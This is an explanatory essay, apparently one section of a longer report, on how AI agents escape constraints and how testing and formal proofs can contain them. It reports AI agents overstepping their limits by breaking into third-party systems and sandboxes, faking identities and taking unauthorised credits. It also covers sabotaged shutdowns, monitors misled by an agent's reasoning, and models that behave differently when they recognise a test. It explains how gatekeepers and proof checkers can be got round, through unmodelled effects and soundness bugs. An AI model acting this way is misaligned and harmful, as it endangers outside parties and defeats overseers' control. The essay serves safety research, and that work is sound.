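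The biased reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which was itself a language model. In a test after the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about half when that reasoning was removed. OpenAI had found that letting a monitor read an agent's reasoning helps, but it can evidently make the monitor less effective when the agent reaches a convenient but false conclusion.

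The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, turned out to be largely luck. When researchers replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have gone on indefinitely.

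Giving the research model permission to stop had a much larger effect. The researchers told it that if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible, it could end the task without penalty by giving a valid reason. It gave up within four turns in every replay that started when it discovered its target was down, but within ten turns in only 40% of replays that started later, when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real.

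The researchers saw a similar decline when they reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. The reminder stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when three turns of the model's own activity came in between.

A replay starts with everything the model had already done, and in the longer replays another Claude model simulated the computers' responses. The percentages therefore can't show how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Comparisons between versions of the same transcript are more reliable.

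Anthropic found no single cause in training. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, and the rate didn't rise during training, unlike the probing in OpenAI's run. But Anthropic had left out some training tasks that might have helped, in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure without trying to get round it. The company had worried that such tasks made the model lazy, and its staff found the version trained without them much more usable. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 less aligned. Newer Claude models did better in simulated replications, though not perfectly.

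### Wrong means or wrong ends?

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, said of the Hugging Face attack that the model "was doing what it was asked", and Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, said much the same. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a post on LessWrong, quotes both men and interprets them as blaming the instructions rather than the model's alignment. Anthropic accepts that its Claude models were misaligned but thinks they kept to their assigned goals. In its account, they pursued the exercise too single-mindedly and by harmful means.

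Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for years, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that anyone who had read the literature on AI risk should have regarded the attack as the "most bog-standard possible expectation". He is puzzled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was so shaken, since Altman knows that literature. He also criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for drawing comfort from how little harm the attack did, which he compares to judging a hurricane by the light rain that arrives first. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, another LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as "mostly prosaic".

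These views are more compatible than they sound. Omohundro and Bostrom never assumed that a dangerous system must have sinister goals, and Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test fits their prediction fairly well. Saying that the agent was only pursuing its task explains the break-in but doesn't contradict that prediction.

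But Stamos's description is overstated. OpenAI had asked its agents to use one specified flaw and told them nothing else would count, and many of them wrote that the attack was out of scope. His description fits Anthropic's incidents better, since those prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompts had made the limits clear. Its later experiments make this less certain, because the reminder to Mythos 5 became much less effective within three turns.

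The idea that only the means were wrong, not the ends, also fits Anthropic's models better than OpenAI's. In all seven runs, Claude kept to the exercise it had been given. Some of OpenAI's agents adopted goals from other agents and sacrificed their own tasks for the group. OpenAI lists this among the four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident. The agents' goals changed only slightly, since the group was still trying to pass the test, but nobody had assigned them that shared project.

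The LessWrong post about the OpenAI models suggests there may be a broader pattern of agents pursuing objectives outside their tasks. The main evidence is a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that an agent had left notes in OpenAI's systems explaining how agents could free themselves from internal constraints. The sources also said monitoring systems had become disconnected during earlier tests. If an agent wrote such notes when no task gave it a reason to, they would be the best evidence so far that a model wanted freedom for its own sake. But OpenAI's agents are known to have told each other how to reach the internet so that they could cheat, and these notes may have served the same purpose.

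An agent that wanted to escape for its own sake would have little reason to accept an offer to end its task, because ending the task wouldn't get it out. The research model accepted such an offer every time it came early enough, and Opus 4.6 tried to stop eight times before its run ended. OpenAI's agents were also concentrated on tasks that no model had solved. Together, these findings suggest that most of the pressure came from tasks the agents could neither complete nor leave. Both companies are now expanding training that rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible.

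## What do controlled tests show, and what does good behaviour in a test prove?

Many of the agents that crossed boundaries in 2026 were stuck on tasks they could not complete within the rules. To find out whether being stuck causes this behaviour, researchers have to give the same model the same task with and without a permitted way to finish it. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko did this in *Instrumental Choices* with ten language models working through a computer terminal.

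### A shortcut at work

The experiment used seven tasks of the kind a company might give a remote assistant, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The agent can scale the service down or ask for an extension, but it can also take credits from another team without the approval that company policy requires. In another, it can tamper with the controls that are about to shut down the machine it is working on. The prompts never mentioned the shortcuts. Software checked the files and accounts after each run, so the scores don't depend on what an agent wrote about its own conduct.

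Every model did each task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two versions permitted the shortcut and a third stated the rule only vaguely, so not all 86 runs were violations. The paper's figures imply that between 48 and 57 broke a clear rule.

| Version of the task | Compared with | Difference in shortcut rate (percentage points) |
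|---|---|---|
| Permitted route blocked | Permitted route open | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Shortcut forbidden | +6.2 |
| Rule stated vaguely | Rule stated clearly | +4.8 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | Shortcut permitted and useful | −7.6 |

Blocking the permitted route made the largest difference. By the same calculation, agents took a clearly forbidden shortcut in between 1% and 2.5% of runs when they had another way to finish, and in 17% to 19% when they didn't. Obeying the ban barely hindered them in the first case but usually kept them from finishing the task in the second, so we would expect this pattern if binding constraints create pressure. Even then, agents avoided the shortcut in more than 80% of runs. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

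The agents usually tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut when that procedure stalled. In the budget task, a model called GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after scaling down, so it took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Models took the shortcut in 5.1% of runs on average, but the rate varied widely between them. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, each taking the shortcut in about 17% of its runs. The other eight models together took it in 2.2% of theirs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases.

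Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran the two Gemini models again on those three tasks, with the permitted route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them to report obstacles instead of breaking policy cut this to 4 of 18. Giving them an official way to report an obstacle, and counting that report as finishing the task, also cut it to 4 of 18. The samples are small, and the reminder worked much better on one model (from 7 of 9 runs to none) than on the other (from 6 of 9 to 4). Still, the result resembles what happened when Anthropic's research model received permission to stop.

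### Shutting down before the work is done

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models would let someone switch them off. Each model worked through maths problems and had to submit its answers at the end. Partway through, it received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

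In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suggested that the model behaved this way because it had two instructions it could not both follow, and nobody had said which mattered more. This explanation is simpler than the drive for survival that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, which the behaviour resembles. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away, so even looking at a file first counted as a failure.

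With no advance warning about the shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown raised this to 84%. When the researchers added that this instruction took precedence over all others, compliance reached 100%, and it stayed there when they told the model it would be wiped and replaced. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

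A participant in a one-week research sprint run by BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, repeated part of this on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs under Palisade's instructions, compared with the 23.4% Palisade had reported, and in none under the clarified instructions. Palisade had tried clearer instructions of its own, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tested those too and confirmed that they worked less well, so the exact wording matters a great deal.

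One commenter on the post objected that a model given a clear instruction may still reason that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, but care more about obeying. The reply distinguished this reasoning about the current task from a general tendency towards self-preservation, for which the experiments give little evidence. The claim that capable systems try to escape requires only the task-based reasoning, as Russell's coffee-fetching robot illustrates. But a model that resists only to finish its task will, unlike a caged tiger, stop resisting if it is told in advance that shutdown takes priority. People can give such instructions only for the conflicts they foresee.

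### Rebuilding the cyber incidents

After its models entered outside systems in 2026, Anthropic built simulations to see how often they would do so again. One set reproduced the hacking exercises and had no solution within the permitted scope. Another set used ordinary programming tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. An AI system acting as auditor ran the simulated world. In the hacking exercises, an action counted as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, deceived a person, planted something malicious or broke into a third party's system.

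| Model, roughly from oldest to newest | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The absolute figures are probably higher than they would be in any ordinary setting, because the auditor tried to bring out bad behaviour and the tasks were designed to be impossible. The comparisons between models are more useful, although Anthropic doubts that they rank the models precisely.

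Greater capability did not reliably make these models more likely to try to escape. Mythos 5.1, the most capable of them, never tried to get out of its sandbox, while the older and weaker Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs. OpenAI reports a similar result on difficult or impossible tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. Both companies also changed their training between models, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability, but they do show that developers can make a model more capable and get less of this behaviour.

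An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) better isolates the effect of training. Researchers further trained a Claude Opus model on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking. The resulting model broke out of simulated sandboxes and attacked simulated companies, while the original model did not misbehave to the same degree. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a model trained this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, but none of the eight production models in the table did so.

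Training can also reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained from the same checkpoint, midway through training, on a broader set of tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the other version 2.8.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour by accident while comparing two simulated networks that it uses for hacking exercises. It ran seven models on these networks a total of 122 times, deliberately giving them access to the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of these runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, and the other five models in none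 of their 44.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The nine Mythos 5 runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

An error in some prompts explains part of this behaviour, because it led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But in other runs, agents acted the same way although they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The tests also differed in how explicitly they stated the limits. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. AISI says that it never specifically told the agents to keep off the open internet or to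 avoid manipulating people, since this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment that may be false.

No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, but the agents there already had the internet access that OpenAI's agents had broken out to get, so they had much less reason to try.

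### Unwilling, unable or waiting

A system that stays within its constraints during a test may be unwilling to leave, unable to find a way out, or waiting for a better opportunity. Testers can make inability a less likely explanation by making the way out easy. Anthropic did this in its version of the Hugging Face attack, keeping the security flaws simple so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. But an easy way out doesn't show whether a system that stays is unwilling or waiting, and a cautious system may suspect a trap.

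How much a clean test should reassure us can be calculated with Bayes' theorem. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a system would leave if it judged that it could. Otherwise, it would never try. Let $h$ be the probability that a system of the first kind nevertheless holds back in any one test. After $n$ clean tests, the probability that the system is of this kind is

$$\frac{0.3\,h^n}{0.3\,h^n + 0.7}.$$

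If $h$ is 0.5, ten clean tests bring the probability down from 30% to 0.04%. If $h$ is 0.9, they bring it down only to 13%, and the testers would need 36 clean tests to get below 1%. If the system always holds back when someone is testing it, $h$ is 1 and the probability stays at 30% after any number of tests.

The testers don't know $h$ and can't learn it from clean results alone. Suppose they split their 30% equally, with 10% for each of these three values. After ten clean tests, the total falls to 16%, of which 12 percentage points are for a system that always holds back. That possibility is now slightly more likely than the 10% it started at, because the clean tests have made the other two values less likely. Further tests of the same sort can't bring the total below 12.5%.

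The formula also assumes that the system's choice in one test is independent of its choice in the next. Suppose instead that $h$ is 0.5 because the system has an even chance of recognising the whole series as a test and, if it does, holds back every time. Ten clean results are then no stronger evidence than one, and the probability falls to 18% instead of 0.04%. Ten tests that have little in common can therefore be better evidence than a thousand runs of a single test.

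Repeated runs are good evidence of how often something happens under fixed conditions. After 1,000 runs without a failure, like those in the shutdown experiment, testers can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate in that exact situation is below 0.3%. A company that puts 20,000 agents in that situation might still see up to 60 failures. The figure also doesn't cover situations where the model can tell it isn't being tested.

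Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of the case where $h$ is 1. If a system can react to any sign that it is being tested, a finite set of tests can't establish that it is aligned. Good results show only that the system complies under those tests, and some systems that pass may behave quite differently elsewhere. As an example, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary training on examples to make a small Llama model comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behave differently when it didn't. The proof concerns only what is possible, so it gives no reason to think that most models are like this. Tests can still reveal failures, and they often do.

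### Models that recognise tests

The case where $h$ is 1 would matter little if models couldn't tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model was scored by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

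A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. In *Instrumental Choices*, only 11 of the 1,680 runs contained a clear sign that the model suspected a test, although the search did not cover encrypted reasoning. In ten of those runs, the models avoided the shortcut. In the other, a Gemini model noted that it might be in a safety test and took the shortcut anyway. More contrived tests are easier to spot. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail and murder because the model had so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

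Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply at once with a shutdown message, it raised the possibility that the message was part of the real puzzle. The share was 89% when its instructions had told it in advance to allow a shutdown. In Anthropic's hacking simulations, the model treated something as fake in every run where it took a severely harmful action. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

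Those models correctly believed they were in a simulation, so their results may overstate what they would do to real people. But Mythos 5 had wrongly believed the same thing while on the real internet.

Two further papers argue that models' awareness of being tested takes more than one form. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models frame their suspicion of a test in different ways and that the framing affects how they behave, so suppressing all mention of tests is a poor goal.

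All this makes GPT-6 Astra's perfect score harder to interpret. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. Apollo's tests were separate from the one where Astra never exceeded its scope, but they show that a well-behaved model may often have suspected it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

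Reading the model's reasoning is also less helpful than it used to be. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. It also found that Astra can deliberately underperform in a test without its monitors noticing, but researchers had told it to evade them, so this is evidence of ability, not inclination. But in a simulation built from more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That improvement is more persuasive than a perfect score on a test designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, because tasks drawn from everyday work should be harder to recognise as tests.

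### The audits that gave no warning

Anthropic audited Mythos 5 before releasing it and admits that the audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. The version it released had scored slightly worse on the alignment tests than the one it rejected, but the difference was no larger than the variation it had seen between past runs.

Mythos 5 did not need to hide anything to pass the audits, because they had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. In the Bayesian calculation, $h$ is 1 both when a test never creates the temptation and when a system always holds back, so the two have the same effect. Gaps in the tests are a less sinister explanation than a model waiting for a chance to misbehave, and evaluators can do more about them.

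The new scenarios are a standard part of Anthropic's testing before release, and the company is adding runs with thousands of steps, impossible tasks and groups of agents. These additions are based on failures that have already happened, and Anthropic expects other gaps remain.

The company also searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many kinds of evaluation, for failures that nobody had thought to test for. Software picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. It could detect only what models did with the access they had, so it doesn't show how many other models would have left their sandboxes if they had found a way out.

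## Can a mathematical proof make a constraint impossible to escape?

A system that passes many tests may still behave differently in a situation that nobody tried. *Formal verification* can cover every situation by proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for all possible inputs. If the program is a barrier, those inputs include any that a very capable AI system might send it.

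Suppose a program controls a factory's pump and must never release more than five units of water in an hour. An AI system sends it requests, and the program keeps a record, $s$, of how much it has released so far that hour. When the system asks for $r$ units, the program releases either $r$ or the remaining allowance, $5-s$, whichever is smaller. The record then becomes

$$s + \min(r,\,5-s) \;\le\; s + (5-s) = 5.$$

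The record starts each hour at 0 and no request can push it above 5, so it stays within the limit. A tester could try a million sequences of requests and still miss one that fails, but the one-line proof covers every sequence because it holds for any $r$.

Proofs about real programs are much longer, so engineers write them with a *proof assistant* such as Lean. A person or an AI system writes the program, the specification and the proof in a precise language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one can be extremely hard. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) cite a checker for MetaMath, a similar system, that is only 300 lines long.

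The difficulty of finding proofs has kept formal verification rare. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from the British research funding agency ARIA, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. But in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for an ARIA programme of that name, Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

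### World model, specification and verifier

A proof can establish which commands a program sends, but whether those commands hurt anyone depends on their effects in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues therefore call for three components in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification in that model.

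The certificate can be a complete proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. The definition also requires the model to include all future effects that matter to the specification, and to be conservative where feasible. Most of the disagreement about the proposal is over whether anyone can meet this demanding condition.

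Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow tasks, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region. "Harmful advice" is much harder to define for a chatbot, because the harm depends on many facts about the person who takes the advice. Designers can substitute something easier to measure, but a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary cases may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a strong optimiser may need a highly accurate specification, which fits Russell's loophole principle.

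They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to reduce the pressure to optimise. A system can fully satisfy "at most five units an hour", but it could always do a little more to meet "the more fish in the river, the better". A capped score can also be fully satisfied.

### Holding a system that wants to leave

If a proof rules out any gap in a constraint, it no longer matters whether the system wants to escape or how clever it is. Tegmark and Omohundro base their case on the claim that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible". People could even accept a proof from the system they are trying to control, since a sound checker rejects a false proof whoever wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. They would also build chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it complies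 with the rules.

They also argue that this is probably the only way to avoid catastrophe. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way.

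However, the theorem doesn't guarantee a proof short enough for anyone to find. A memory of just 300 bits has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A system can therefore be safe even if nobody ever manages to prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro are still right that its owners wouldn't know it was safe. The practical solution is to design programs that are easy to prove things about. This is also the usual answer to undecidability results, because those results concern arbitrary programs.

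It is difficult to prove things about today's neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that provably safe systems will mostly not be neural networks, and hope that AI can extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. A gatekeeper is a way to use the network without rewriting it, because the proof only has to cover what the network proposes.

### How a gatekeeper works

Suppose the AI system now plans the factory's pumping an hour at a time. A gatekeeper would work as follows:

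1. People write the world model and the specification, and keep both where the AI system can't edit them.
2. The AI system proposes a schedule and attaches a proof that the schedule meets the specification in the model.
3. The checker confirms that every step of the proof is valid, and that the conclusion concerns this schedule and this specification. Otherwise the system could attach a perfectly good proof of something else.
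4. If the proof passes, the gatekeeper sends the schedule to the pump. If it fails, the gatekeeper sends nothing or hands over to a simple backup controller.

The gatekeeper's check doesn't depend on the system's reasons, so it works the same way for a hostile system as for a helpful one. But the gatekeeper also rejects safe schedules for which the system can't find a proof.

Ammann would add a monitor that compares readings from the real equipment with the model's predictions, so people can spot anomalies that might affect safety. The monitor is useful because the model may be wrong. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a proof certificate as an argument that a controller combined with a world model meets its specification, so the certificate doesn't cover real equipment that behaves differently from the model.

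### The pump that nobody modelled

Now suppose the factory has a second pump, which can draw up to three units an hour from the same river, and nobody put it in the model. The gatekeeper approves a schedule that draws five units an hour with the first pump. If the second pump runs at full power, the river loses eight. The proof is still correct, because it established only that the first pump would draw at most five.

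The second pump might be running for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the extra draw is an ordinary engineering error. But the AI system might also be able to start the pump, for instance by filing a maintenance request that an employee carries out. The system could then get around the limit despite the proof.

Even the one-line proof about the original program leaves a gap, because the program accepts negative requests. If the AI system asks for −5 units, the program subtracts 5 from its record, but no water goes back into the river. By alternating requests for 5 and −5, the system could draw five units again and again while the record moved between 0 and 5. A line of code that refuses negative requests would fix this. But someone has to notice the problem first, and rechecking the proof won't reveal it, because the proof covers only the record and not the water that the limit was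 supposed to protect.

A designer can allow for things that nobody has measured. Suppose the designer knows about the second pump but not when it runs. The designer can model it as drawing anything from 0 to 3 units and require the specification to hold in every case. The gatekeeper will then approve at most 2 units from the first pump, and the river will lose at most 5 whatever the second pump does, provided there is no third pump. Engineers call this a *conservative over-approximation*. Its drawback is that the factory gives up three units of permitted water whenever the second pump is off. If the second pump could draw six units, the gatekeeper would have to reject every schedule, because the second pump alone could exceed the limit.

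Even a complete world model wouldn't fix a mistake in the specification, such as a limit that covers the river but not the well.

### How much of the world fits in a model?

Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to apply proofs to more than pumps, including biochemical design software that would produce only designs proven safe for humans, and drones that couldn't fly without a proof of safety. Sceptics object that nobody can build the models these proofs would need. Predicting whether a new virus will make people ill might require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation of one unusually simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. Society is at least as hard to model, because the harm a text does depends on who reads it and what they do next.

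Even a perfect model would need data about the present state of the world. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain alone produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The hardware also has to match the design that the proof assumes. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe an attack in which a rare instruction charges a capacitor hidden in a chip until the capacitor opens a back door. A proof about the chip's published design would still be valid but wouldn't reveal the capacitor, so someone would have to inspect the chip itself.

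Defenders have responded partly by narrowing their claims. They point out that biologists could list the DNA sequences a synthesiser is permitted to make, and the proof would only have to show that it makes nothing else. The synthesiser wouldn't have to work out which sequences are dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest modelling people by allowing for a range of behaviour, as with the second pump, so the model doesn't have to predict exactly what a person will do. Defenders also accept that the method suits electricity grids and supply chains much better than chatbots.

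The reply about narrower claims is convincing for a machine like the synthesiser, although biologists still have to decide what goes on the list. Allowing for a range of human behaviour helps less because the range is so wide. If the model includes people who do whatever a message asks of them, hardly any message will be provably safe. A useful guarantee needs an assumption about what people won't do, but Armstrong expected persuasion to be the main way out of a good physical box.

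Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage over testing, where people easily forget what they have assumed. Their other argument is weaker. They reason that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an escape plan only has to work reasonably often, whereas a proof of safety has to rule out every way an action could do harm, so a model that is good enough for the plan might not be good enough for the proof.

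Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider superintelligent AI very dangerous, but they don't demand a proof of safety before anyone builds it. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle. They quote Einstein on the laws of mathematics: "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality."

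Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an attack called rowhammer. A proof based on a computer's circuit diagram might show that no program can change a certain memory cell. But a program can electrically disturb that cell and change its contents by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side. They say they would accept justified risks without a proof, and that they oppose building superintelligence now because they expect it to end in disaster.

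Dalrymple and colleagues define every guarantee relative to a model, so they need not dispute Einstein's remark. The disagreement is over how closely a model can match the world where it matters. Rowhammer exploited an electrical disturbance that a sensible model of computer memory left out. Engineers who know about the attack can include that disturbance in their next model, but they can't include an effect that nobody has discovered yet, and a system much more capable than its designers might discover it first.

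### Would an optimiser look for the gap?

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a model has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of error at each step, a plan that is provably safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. When $\epsilon$ is one in 10,000, that minimum is about 90% over 1,000 steps and about 37% over 10,000.

But $\epsilon$ can depend on how the system chooses its plans. Suppose the second pump is an automatic backup that starts when the water pressure drops. The gatekeeper, whose model omits the backup, would approve 10,000 schedules, and 100 of them let the pressure drop. A system that picks an approved schedule at random will start the backup one time in a hundred, but a system that models the backup and maximizes the water delivered will start it every time, because those 100 schedules can deliver up to eight units and the others can't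 deliver more than five.

The gatekeeper makes this kind of selection more likely in one respect. It rejects every schedule that exceeds the limit in its model, so a system can get more than five units only through something the model leaves out. An optimiser can find such a schedule without looking for errors in the model, just by comparing approved plans by their real results.

This requires a binding limit and a source of information that the gatekeeper's model lacks. If the factory needs only four units, the backup offers nothing extra. If the system plans with the gatekeeper's own model, that model will predict no benefit from letting the pressure drop, so the system will do so only by chance. Training can remove this second protection if the reward depends on how much water actually arrives, because it will then favour schedules that start the backup, even if the system never represents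 the second pump.

Designers can also reduce the system's freedom to choose. For a question with one right answer, the gatekeeper could demand a proof that no other answer is correct. The system could then give the answer or withhold it, but it couldn't pick a version with a side effect useful to itself. Most practical tasks, however, have many acceptable solutions, and a system with a better model of the world than the gatekeeper has can choose among them for reasons the gatekeeper can't detect.

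### When the checker is wrong

A system behind a gatekeeper might also get a false proof accepted by exploiting a *soundness bug*, a fault that lets a proof checker accept a false statement. One such bug makes the checker worthless against an attacker who knows about it, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

The closest thing to a documented case of a model exploiting a fault by itself dates from 2025. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs, produced three wrong solutions that apparently exploited a fault in how Lean reported errors. A command that searches for useful theorems could suppress the error messages, so a failed proof looked like a success. The kernel had not accepted these theorems, and the developers would have caught the problem if they had checked whether Lean had recorded them. Nothing suggests that the model understood it was exploiting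 a fault.

In 2026, people found faults in Lean's kernel, including one that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), a malicious program could use this fault to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder ways to cheat were already available. The fault did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

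That procedure failed six days later. Ramana Kumar had found another kernel fault and used it to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, in the Lean Language Reference (2026), confirms that a proof exploiting the fault could pass even the recommended procedure. Nanoda, an independently written checker, didn't have this fault but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, writes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* that the developers pushed a fix one hour after the report.

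Kumar's double exploit matters because engineers often rely on redundancy. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation, in which two components that fail independently, each at most once in $n$ cases, fail together at most once in $n^2$. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one proof in a thousand, both would wrongly accept the same proof only once in a million. This calculation works for accidental errors, but a proof built to trigger both faults will get past both checkers every time.

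The Collatz "disproof" was a deliberate demonstration. Kumar used it to launch a company whose own checker, Candle, comes with a proof that it works correctly. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* notes that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat, but predicts that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both AI and people.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another fault, caused by a mismatch between a definition and the code meant to implement it. The security company Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. By its logical definition, a one-byte piece from an astronomically distant position is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole string. By evaluating the function both ways, the researchers proved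 that an empty string equals a non-empty one, which let them prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. The logical definition was effectively an inaccurate model of the compiled code.

The Lean Language Reference's notes for version 4.33.0 list several more kernel repairs and warn that some of the faults could defeat the recommended procedure unless users also ran an outside checker. In each of these 2026 cases, a person set out to find or demonstrate a fault, so the cases are evidence that models can help search for faults, but not that models cheat this way unprompted.

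In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argued that a trusted kernel is much harder to reward-hack than ordinary software tests, because a program must be correct in all cases, not just the tested ones. This still seems right, since flawed tests are far more common than flawed kernels. But a gatekeeper has to withstand attack for as long as a fault goes unreported, and the quick repair in July doesn't show how long that is.

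### Cheaper proofs and a narrower ambition

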